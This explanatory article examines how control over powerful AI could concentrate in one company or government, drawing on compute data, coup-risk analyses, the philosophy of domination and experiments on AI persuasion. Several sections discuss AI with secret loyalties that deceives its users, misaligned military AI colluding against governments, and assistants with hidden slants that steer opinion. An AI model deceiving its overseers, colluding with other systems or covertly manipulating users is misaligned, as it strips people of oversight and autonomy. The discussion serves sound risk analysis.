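# Who controls powerful AI: the risk of a single controller, and what past monopolies over printing, broadcasting and social media show

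## What does it mean for one entity to control powerful AI?

Concentration of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a state in which very few people decide what the most capable AI systems do and who may use them. Those people might run a company, sit in a government, or form a small group inside either. The subject has drawn attention because several frontier developers (companies or state bodies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability) are working towards superintelligence. A superintelligence is an AI system, or many copies of one, that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Much research on such systems concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue its intended aims. Solving alignment would not settle whose aims those are, and one case that worries writers on concentration is a system that perfectly obeys one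 person.

### Weights and compute

Most leading AI systems are built around large language models. To make one, a developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Software gives the network pieces of text, has it predict the next fragment, measures the error, and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. After trillions of fragments, the network predicts well enough to write, translate and program. The developer then trains it further by rewarding the answers it wants and penalising the rest. This phase shapes much of the model's behaviour, including what it refuses and whose instructions it follows first. The final numbers are called the model weights. Anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model and alter it.

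The specialised chips and data centres that do this work are called compute. Training a model takes a great deal of it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure it labels speculative. It puts the training of V4 Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, at about a seventh of that. Producing one answer with a finished model takes far less compute than training it, but every answer uses more, and running more copies at once requires more chips. Those chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand for them still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). The weights, by contrast, are a file that anyone with access can copy. A thief who got hold of the file could run the model, but would need a data centre to run a million copies of it.

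### Three kinds of control

Controlling a model can mean possessing its weights and the compute that runs them. It can also mean setting how the model behaves. Developers do this through training, and some publish a model specification, a document stating how their AI systems are meant to behave and whose instructions take priority. A third meaning is deciding who may use the model and how capable a version they get. A developer can keep a model in-house, sell its answers without exposing the weights, or give the public a weaker version. It can also use staged access, releasing the model first, or only, to selected users because of what it can do.

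One firm may hold all three, but the market has split them between firms. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists their main suppliers as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave for OpenAI, and Amazon and Google for Anthropic. Google also competes with Anthropic. Another rival, xAI, has agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, OpenAI takes part of the revenue but has no operational control over the machines. Suppliers like these don't write their customers' model specifications, but they could, in principle, decline to renew the contracts.

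Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, split control further. The developer gives up control over behaviour and access, since users can retrain the model and nobody can recall the copies, but it keeps any advantage it has in compute. A developer can also lose control against its will. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, note that hackers could take over a system, or a government could seize it through policy or force, either of which would shift control almost instantly.

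### Power, and when its concentration is extreme

Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants, even when others resist. This power can be economic, political, military or epistemic (control over facts and knowledge).

They set three conditions for concentration to count as extreme. AI must enable a single actor or small group to acquire the power, that actor or group must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the resulting order must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. *Extreme power concentration*, a study by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, instead defines it as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. Under that definition, capturing even the strongest government would not be enough, because no single institution makes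 all those decisions now. According to the study, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%.

Both definitions are hard to meet. A company that sold 90% of the world's AI services would be a monopolist in the ordinary sense, but it would meet neither definition if regulators could still break it up and customers could still leave. Stead and Hobbs's definition also excludes a controller who could disempower most people but chooses not to. Such a person has power in Weber's sense, which requires only the ability, but has not yet produced an extreme concentration of power. Figures on today's AI industry are relevant only to how power is acquired. Whether a lead in AI would turn into political rule is a separate question.

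### Information monopolies

An information monopoly is control by one body, or a closed group, over a main channel through which people learn and communicate. The idea owes most to the Canadian economic historian Harold Innis, who wrote of "monopolies of knowledge" in *Empire and Communications* (1950) and *The Bias of Communication* (1951). Innis borrowed the word "monopoly" from economics and argued that a dominant medium favours the people who control its materials and have the skill to use it. In ancient Egypt a difficult script limited writing to scribes and priests, and in medieval Europe the monasteries had the parchment, the copyists and the knowledge of Latin. Such a monopolist needs to control only the channel, not all the facts that pass through it. In Innis's account, these monopolies tend to fall when a new medium develops outside the monopolists' control, as paper and then printing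 did.

Writers on AI draw on past monopolies over communication partly because people now ask AI systems questions they once took to a newspaper, a search engine or a colleague. Whoever sets a widely used model's behaviour is in a position something like a printer's or a broadcaster's, and Stead and Hobbs count censorship, persuasion and the curation of what people see among the ways a controller could disempower people. Writers also turn to history because nobody has observed a superintelligence under single control, whereas the licensing of presses and the ownership of telegraph wires left long records.

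A new technology can also weaken an existing monopoly. 80,000 Hours, for example, credits the printing press with helping to move power from the church towards city merchants. Unlike a press, which only reproduces what somebody has written, an AI model can compose text and do other work. Precedents from publishing are therefore much more relevant to control over what people know than to control over a workforce.

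### How many developers are at the frontier

The count depends on the threshold chosen. Epoch AI combines over 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scores below are for the best-scoring model from each of nine leading developers, using Epoch AI's data to June 2026.

| Developer | Country | Model | ECI score | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
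| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | closed |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | closed |
| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | closed |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | 154.6 | closed |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | closed |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | open |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | open |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 Pro | 149.7 | open |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | closed |

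Four developers, all American, score within eight points of the top, and widening the cut-off to ten points raises the total to seven, three of them Chinese. The same two developers still led in September on a different index, from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second. Meta was the third-ranked developer.

The leading model has changed often. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the ECI for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each, and none stayed in first place for 100 days. This is decent evidence against a standing monopoly, but it overstates how often the leading company changes, because a developer's new model often overtakes its own previous one. By Epoch's scores and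 release dates, OpenAI's models held first place continuously from April to November 2025, about seven months. All the record-holders that Epoch names come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Some of the leads are also too small to mean much. The news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took first place by one point, 161 to 160, but in Epoch's study of lead times, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points. The uncertainty range for each score is more than ten points wide. Epoch says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

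### How far open-weight models trail

Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, up from three in a study covering 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI calculated the lag by taking the top open-weight model on each day and finding the most recent date on which the record-holder was not significantly better. This method favors open models because they can count as having caught up even with a slightly lower score. If the open model must score strictly higher, the lag is six months.

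The average gap in score was eight points, or nearly seven months of progress at the pace of 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures at the frontier since September 2024. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Epoch suspects that its headline number understates the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. A plausible reason is that their makers tune them harder to the public ones.

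Anyone with the hardware can therefore run a model close to what the leaders sold four to seven months earlier. This gives less protection when progress speeds up, because the same lag then means a larger difference in ability.

### Who owns the compute

Ownership of compute has shifted more slowly, and towards the largest holders. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though an item in its newsletter gives a lower figure of about two-thirds. Google alone holds roughly a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Stead and Hobbs attribute over two-thirds to Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone. Epoch AI's estimates imply a lower share for those three, because Meta held about a tenth of the world's compute.

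That ownership series runs through the last quarter of 2025, and the five companies have bought heavily since. Their capital spending reached $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

The companies that own AI chips are not always the ones that use them. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image generation and other uses.

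AI compute could become much more concentrated within a few years. Epoch calculates that if two companies start with 20% and grow a third faster than the world total, they double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, as reported in 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He assumes that the two will take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027 and that new chips will be three to five times as productive per watt as the last generation. Epoch is more doubtful that the pace can continue, because capital spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

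Computing power is even more concentrated by country. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so Epoch could track them through customs records. In October, 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the United States took 72% of the computing power acquired since 2022 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies on less powerful chips and faces American export controls. Those controls give the US government some influence over who can build frontier AI, whether or not it owns any data centres. Even fewer firms operate further up the supply chain. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of AI chip sales at 83% by value in early 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the most advanced semiconductors at around 90%.

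### Models that stay inside the company

Rankings of released models miss systems that developers keep private. Epoch scores a model only when enough public test results exist, and it warns that leading developers do not always release their most capable systems, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data include one such system, Google DeepMind's unreleased "AI co-mathematician", which has no score. A company that held back its best systems would appear in these rankings to have fallen behind.

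The gap between internal and public use can already matter. 80,000 Hours notes that companies deploy some models without releasing them to the public. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes Anthropic's selected partners using Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before its public release. No public index records how long such private leads last. The figures on chips and scores also don't show who inside a company can change a model's instructions, or who has the authority to stop them.

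## How could control of AI become power over everyone else?

Rulers have always needed soldiers to use force, officials to run the state, and workers to produce goods and pay taxes. These people can refuse, and a ruler falls if too many of them do. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar conclude that if AI systems can do the same work, a very small group, or even one person, could seize a state, including an established democracy.

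People plotting an ordinary coup depend on soldiers' support, which they often win by making victory look inevitable. In mature democracies, soldiers stay loyal to the institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same, so attempts are rare. Elsewhere, plotters carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army stayed out of it, so AI could make a coup easier without replacing a whole army.

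The argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, hacking, strategy and persuasion, and that can operate robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. Davidson and his co-authors accept that the systems of 2025 fell far short of this. They say such AI would bring three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

### Singular loyalty

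Human staff's loyalty is conditional, but an AI workforce could have a singular loyalty, meaning that its makers openly build it to obey one leader rather than the law or an institution. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because there would be pressure for AI systems to follow the law, especially in the armed forces.

A head of state who is also commander-in-chief has legitimate authority and can reasonably ask that military robots follow his orders. But if the makers train the robots to obey both the law and the commander without settling which comes first, the robots may carry out an illegal order. Settling this is also hard, because a robot that refuses illegal orders has to judge for itself what is illegal, perhaps during a constitutional crisis in which the courts and the president disagree. Many people would hesitate to give a weapon that discretion. Today's military systems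 follow instructions and leave their human operators to judge legality. A war, or the fear of one, would push governments to deploy robots before settling the command structure.

Once such robots made up enough of the army, their commander could order them to take the capital. A head of government could also gain a lot of power without them. Governments often leave legal powers unused for lack of staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader watch more people and enforce the law selectively against opponents. AI labour would also replace officials who might have refused orders or gone to the press, including those in bodies that exist to check the leader, such as electoral commissions. Political scientists call this gradual removal of checks from inside the system "backsliding".

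### Secret loyalty

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is disposed to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users. This resembles the loyalty of a spy, except that copies of a single compromised system could staff a whole ministry. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, though an official, an employee or a foreign state might also try. The danger is greatest if governments and armies widely adopt compromised systems, because the person those systems really serve could then use them to stage a coup.

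This part of the argument relies heavily on AI that does not yet exist. Researchers can already train models to deceive users about their intentions, but Forethought describes that deception as basic and easy to discover. Building it into a prominent model would also take a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably notice. Both protections could weaken if AI systems become more sophisticated and take over building their successors. Detection methods should improve too, and Forethought doesn't claim that concealment will necessarily succeed. It worries that outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or too little access to the model and its training data.

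### Exclusive access

Neither kind of loyalty does much damage until powerful institutions have given AI substantial work. Exclusive access could be dangerous sooner, because a few people could use AI that is far better at weapons design, hacking or political strategy than anything available to everyone else. Forethought concedes that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same systems, because others could keep the group in check.

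Access to powerful AI could narrow if the number of leading projects shrinks as costs rise, as AI speeds up its own development, or as a government merges projects on security grounds. Fewer people within a project could also have access. A company might keep its most dangerous capabilities from most of its staff while the chief executive insists on an exemption. AI researchers have access today partly because they do the research. If AI took over that work, a handful of executives could be left directing the entire workforce.

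These risk factors could lead to a seizure of power by several routes, which differ in what has to happen first.

| Route | Who might take it | What must already be true |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Head of state or senior commander | The army relies on autonomous weapons that put this person's orders above the law |
| Secret loyalty in the army | Most likely an AI company executive | The army relies on autonomous weapons, and nobody has found the hidden loyalty |
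| Hacking | Anyone with far better cyber capabilities than the defenders | The army relies on autonomous weapons, probably with weaknesses in common |
| Secret military build-up | Head of state, commander or company executive | AI can design and manufacture weapons with almost no human help |
| Conventional coup or backsliding | Head of state or senior officers | Loyal AI runs much of the government, or the plotters have much better AI than their opponents |

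Only the build-up route requires the plotters to make their own weapons. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates its research and then its factories, and becomes so rich that the government tries to break it up. The chief executive responds by ordering the robot workforce to build an army of small drones. Like the others in the report, this scenario is invented. It is meant to show that the steps fit together, and doesn't show how likely they are.

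A coup in one country would not by itself give anyone control of the world, so Forethought adds the premise that very fast AI progress could give the leading country, now the United States and perhaps later China, extreme dominance over the rest. Whoever seized that country would inherit its dominance and could stay in power much longer than past rulers, because strikes would lose their force and AI could replace even close allies.

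### How many workers could one project run?

Forethought estimates that one AI project could have the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers by 2030. The calculation multiplies 1 to 10 billion copies of an AI system by five, because each copy works about five times as many hours as a person. It rests on these assumptions:

- A copy needs no more computation than a human brain to do the same work.
- One company can afford enough compute by 2030 to run 1 to 10 billion such copies, and uses it for that rather than for training new models.
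- Each copy works all 8,760 hours of the year, against about 1,750 for a person.
- There is useful work for every copy, and the labour of a billion copies adds up as the labour of a billion people would.

The assumption about efficiency is the weakest of these. If AI needs *k* times as much computation as a brain to do the same work, the number of workers is the original figure divided by *k*.

| Computation needed, relative to a brain (*k*) | Copies | Equivalent full-time workers |
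|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10 billion | 5–50 billion |
| 1,000 | 1–10 million | 5–50 million |
| 100,000 | 10,000–100,000 | 50,000–500,000 |

If each AI worker needed a thousand times as much compute as a human brain, the project would still have more workers than the Chinese armed forces, the world's largest, which have about two million active members. If each needed a hundred thousand times as much, the project would have too few workers to staff the government of a large country. If the company also used nine-tenths of its compute for training and paying customers, the number of workers in each case would fall by another factor of ten.

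AI could therefore replace most human workers only if something close to the favourable assumption holds, but replacing an AI company's researchers or giving a would-be ruler several thousand expert advisers does not require it. Forethought adds that AI could think far faster than people, but the extra speed would use the same supply of compute unless the software also became more efficient. The estimate also leaves out the robots that AI would need for physical work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and that this could fall below $1 once factories make them at scale, though it accepts that robots able to match people at every task would require significant technical progress.

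### Could a company overpower a state?

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that AI will make states depend on AI companies for protection. Software developers already need AI to find and patch flaws that other AI systems can discover. Auditors may come to need it against automated fraud, police against drones, and armies against other armies' AI. A government can switch suppliers as long as several companies sell systems of similar quality.

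That choice could disappear if AI greatly speeds up AI research. The leading companies have been within a few months of one another, which is a small gap at today's pace. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a three-month lead amounts to about 3.5 points. If progress became ten times as fast (a figure chosen only for illustration), a company three months behind would trail by 35 points. That is nearly three times the gap between the first and ninth developers in June 2026.

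In Cotra's scenario, society might then have to rely on the leading company's AI for protection against that same AI. If the company sold the government systems trained to obey the company's chief executive, the government would in effect be full of double agents. Or the company could keep its AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. 80,000 Hours describes a similar scenario from Hadshar's work, in which the executives of one company come to dominate the United States and eventually the world.

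Cotra says all this depends on how fast AI improves once it can do AI research. If progress stays near its present rate, much of the argument about companies no longer holds. The argument about heads of government is weakened less, because a president who already commands the army needs obedient AI systems more than a lead over competitors.

### The slower economic route

Citizens could lose power even if nobody plans a coup. Governments now depend on their people's work for tax revenue, which gives them a reason to keep those people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Forethought compares the possible effect of AI to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals to become less accountable. A state that could fund itself by taxing a few AI companies would have less reason to look after its citizens, and they would have less leverage against a leader removing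 checks on his power.

Citizens might not even feel neglected. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. Voters accept this because they are getting richer, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people hear and believe. No one in this scenario needs to break the law, so there may be no obvious moment to resist.

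Oil states are an imperfect guide. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can withstand the change in incentives. But oil revenue doesn't replace a country's workers. Norwegian governments still needed teachers, soldiers and engineers, who could still strike. If AI replaced both the taxes and the labour, people would have to rely mostly on the vote to hold governments to account, and in Hadshar's scenario those who shape public opinion have already weakened it.

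### Facial recognition and protest in China

Evidence on part of this argument comes from China, where local police have bought facial-recognition systems since the early 2010s. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether the technology reduces unrest. They used a database of news coverage to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. They combined these with the facial-recognition contracts of local police and other security agencies, which they picked out from nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts.

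Police bought more AI after local unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the figures usually vary, AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes the technology's effect hard to measure, since places with more police AI may have more protest only because protest led the police to buy it.

The researchers used the weather to get around this problem. Rain, thunder and other conditions affect whether people protest on a given day, but have nothing to do with what the police bought months earlier. The researchers combined weather records with information on unrest elsewhere in China to predict when each area was likely to see unrest. They found that unrest-prone weather produced less unrest where the police already had more AI. One standard deviation more police AI cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. When police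 had also bought high-resolution cameras, Beraja and colleagues put the reduction at half, though their coefficients imply a larger one, of between 62% and 70%.

The main result is suggestive, not conclusive. The four versions of the quarter estimate adjust for different local conditions, and two are significant only at the 10% level. Unlike the weather, the stock of police AI is not close to random, so some other feature of the places that bought it could explain the result. That is less likely because AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect on unrest.

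Beraja and colleagues also found that a year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits took desk jobs. The state needed fewer people on the street, where an officer might hesitate to confront a crowd, but it still needed staff to analyse the output. They studied an established government using a narrow tool, and they caution against crediting China's political stability mainly to AI.

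*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after domestic unrest. The imports coincide with declines in the quality of those countries' institutions. AI may be helping leaders escape accountability, but leaders who are already weakening their institutions may also be more likely to buy it.

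### Would power stay distributed anyway?

Rival companies are among those who could stop a would-be ruler. Several developers are now close to the frontier, leads have been short, and a company with competitors has a reason to sell its best systems rather than hoard them. This is a strong reason to doubt that one company could take over, as long as progress is gradual. Forethought replies that a leading company could use a temporary advantage to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage them. Competition also gives less protection against a head of government who can require all the companies to put the government's orders first.

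Governments can stop companies, too. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* rates a private company as less likely to become a de facto world government than a project run by one state or several. The company's own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company and can take it over by force. Linch, a reader replying to Cotra, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. This seems right unless the company's lead grows faster than officials can notice and respond. But nationalisation would give the executive branch control of the same systems, and there would be no stronger domestic body to restrain it. The government's ability to intervene therefore lowers the risk from chief executives but may raise the risk from presidents.

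Physical limits would slow some routes much more than others. Building a secret army takes factories, materials, energy and time for testing, and even a brilliant design doesn't shorten every step. An AI company also depends on chips from a supply chain that runs largely through Taiwan, which others could cut off. These limits make the scenario of the chief executive and his drones the least convincing, at least over a period of months. They offer little protection against someone who takes over weapons the army has already built, and almost none against a leader who uses AI to monitor opponents and win elections. The slow step in those routes is persuading institutions to adopt AI, and military competition could speed that up.

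A would-be ruler might also lose power to his own AI systems. Forethought expects that if the systems only appeared to share his aims, a coup might succeed for a while, until they took power for themselves. Cotra raises the possibility that misaligned AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries could cooperate against both governments, even if the systems had different goals. A would-be ruler who foresaw this would have a good reason not to attempt a coup, but one who believed his systems were loyal would go ahead, and the public would lose control either to him or to the systems.

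## How could a single controller erode personal autonomy?

Control over AI could also reach people through the assistants they consult every day, with no coup and no army. Personal autonomy is the ability to run one's life by one's own reasons, and it could shrink while elections, courts and markets carry on much as before. The argument for this has four premises:

1. People come to rely on AI systems for information and advice, and to act on their behalf.
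2. Whoever sets the behaviour of those systems can shape which options people notice and what they believe about them.
3. With no rival supplier, people have no second answer to compare with the first and nowhere else to go. They can neither detect the shaping nor leave.
4. People who can neither detect nor escape someone's power over their choices live at that person's discretion.

The conclusion is that people under a single controller lose autonomy even if the controller never uses its power.

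Suppose a nurse asks her AI assistant to find her a new job. It lists ten vacancies and leaves out an eleventh, at a hospital that has criticised the controller. All ten jobs are real, and nobody has stopped her from applying for the other one. But she would probably discover the omission only by asking somebody else, which she may no longer be in the habit of doing.

Evidence can support or undermine the first three premises, which are about people, technology and markets, but the fourth is a claim about what freedom is, and philosophers disagree about it.

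### Does unused power make people unfree?

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gave the best-known defence of the fourth premise in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that freedom is the absence of domination. A person is dominated when someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, whether or not that power is used. On the more familiar view, freedom is the absence of interference, so a slave is free while his master gives no orders. Pettit thinks the slave is unfree even then, because he can do as he likes only because his master lets him.

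Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices that another person is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the person interfering to take the other's interests or opinions into account. A kind master who never interferes therefore still dominates, because he could interfere whenever he liked. A law that citizens can contest and repeal does not dominate them, even though it interferes with their choices.

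On this account, even a benevolent controller of AI makes people unfree if the first three premises hold. Users would depend on the controller's intentions staying good, and on the intentions of whoever ran the company or ministry next. They would be freer if they had their own check on the controller, such as a court that could punish steering or a rival they could switch to.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend versions of the older view, reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is. They measure a person's overall freedom by the combinations of actions open to her and how likely others are to prevent each combination. A master usually reduces a slave's freedom on this measure, because the slave cannot both do as he likes and be insolent. But if the powerful person is very unlikely to interfere, the loss of freedom is tiny. Kramer imagines a giant who could rule his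 neighbours but prefers to live alone in the hills. Kramer finds it odd to call those neighbours unfree.

Pettit answers that a slave could make interference less likely by flattering his master, but that this wouldn't make him free. Carter and Kramer can respond that a slave who has to flatter has already lost every course of action that doesn't include flattery. Another critic, Thomas Simpson, objects that Pettit's theory makes everyone unfree all the time, because any large enough group of neighbours could overpower a person. This objection has less force against a monopoly on AI, because a single controller already has the means to act and, unlike a crowd, doesn't first have to organise itself.

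The disagreement changes which evidence matters. For Pettit it is enough to show that a controller could steer people unchecked, whereas Carter and Kramer also need to know how likely it is to do so. Even a low probability can add up if control lasts. If the chance that a controller starts steering its users were 1% each year, an invented figure, it would be about 10% over ten years and 26% over thirty. An entrenched monopoly could therefore take away a good deal of people's freedom on either account, though on Carter and Kramer's the loss depends on a probability that nobody knows.

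### Persuasion and manipulation

A controller can change people's minds without wronging them, by persuading them with reasons they can examine and reject. Manipulation instead bypasses their judgement or exploits its weak points, and Pettit counts it as a form of interference, alongside force and threats.

Philosophers have found manipulation hard to define. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. This definition fits much online advertising but does not easily cover guilt trips, which can work even when the victim sees what is happening. Robert Noggle proposes instead that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards the manipulator thinks those should meet. Leaving the vacancy off the nurse's list is manipulation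 under both definitions if the controller ordered it, because the controller wants her to believe falsely that the list is complete. If the vacancy is missing because of a gap in the training data, she is just as badly informed but nobody has manipulated her.

True statements can also manipulate people if somebody selects them to mislead, so experiments on persuasion can measure how far people's opinions move but can rarely show whether those people had a fair chance to judge.

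### How much people already rely on AI

Many people now use AI to learn about the world and to express themselves. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people draft and refine text with AI, and that the practice has spread into politics and law. People also defer to AI on small matters. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI system built with a bias. When the system disagreed, they changed their answer 33% of the time.

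None of this yet amounts to the reliance that the first premise describes. Someone who drafts letters with a chatbot can still write one without it, and most users can consult a search engine or a friend. The premise is a forecast, and it becomes more plausible as assistants take over whole tasks such as bookings, purchases and applications.

### How persuasive are chatbots?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each person talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive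 combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points overall, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with ten times as much training compute adding about 1.6 points. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive.

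These results support the second premise, because the choices that mattered most are ones a developer makes when setting a model's behaviour. They also suggest that companies other than the leading ones could make a persuasive model. The researchers had a small open-weight model write at least twelve candidate replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the reply most likely to change the listener's mind. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

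The models were also less accurate when they were more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had instructions to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The models changed minds by producing a great many claims, and the errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling a different model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

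*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, compared AI systems with five groups of human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, AI systems and humans argued for one of ten British policies in text chats, and the researchers measured how much opinions shifted compared with a non-political chat with ChatGPT.

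| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from one experiment and the other leads come from all three pooled, so calculating AI's score from each row won't give exactly the same result.

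The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. The coaching made no statistically significant difference to their results.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. It is less clear whether listeners were learning anything reliable. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

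The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for it. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the humans. The effect on donations had disappeared within about four and a half months. A single conversation therefore gives little control over anybody, though two points could still decide a close referendum. A monopoly supplier's AI would talk to people daily, and these experiments did not test whether the effects of many conversations accumulate.

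The participants were also paid volunteers who discussed politics with a chatbot for a median of 14 minutes, which few people do unprompted. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive AI could give its suppliers power even if every campaign had equal access to it, because a supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for.

### Assistants with a hidden slant

The autonomy argument is mostly about assistants that influence people's opinions while seeming to help with something else. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Independent judges found that the assistant changed the opinions in the posts, and a later survey showed that the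 writers' own views had shifted too.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a chatbot with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants asked it about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot became more supportive of conservative topics than Democrats who used the neutral one. Based on the study's coefficient, their odds of a more conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high.

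In another task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. After talking with the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5 points. Republicans who talked with the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0 points. Both groups moved against their party's usual priorities, although the budget was imaginary and the researchers measured the change immediately.

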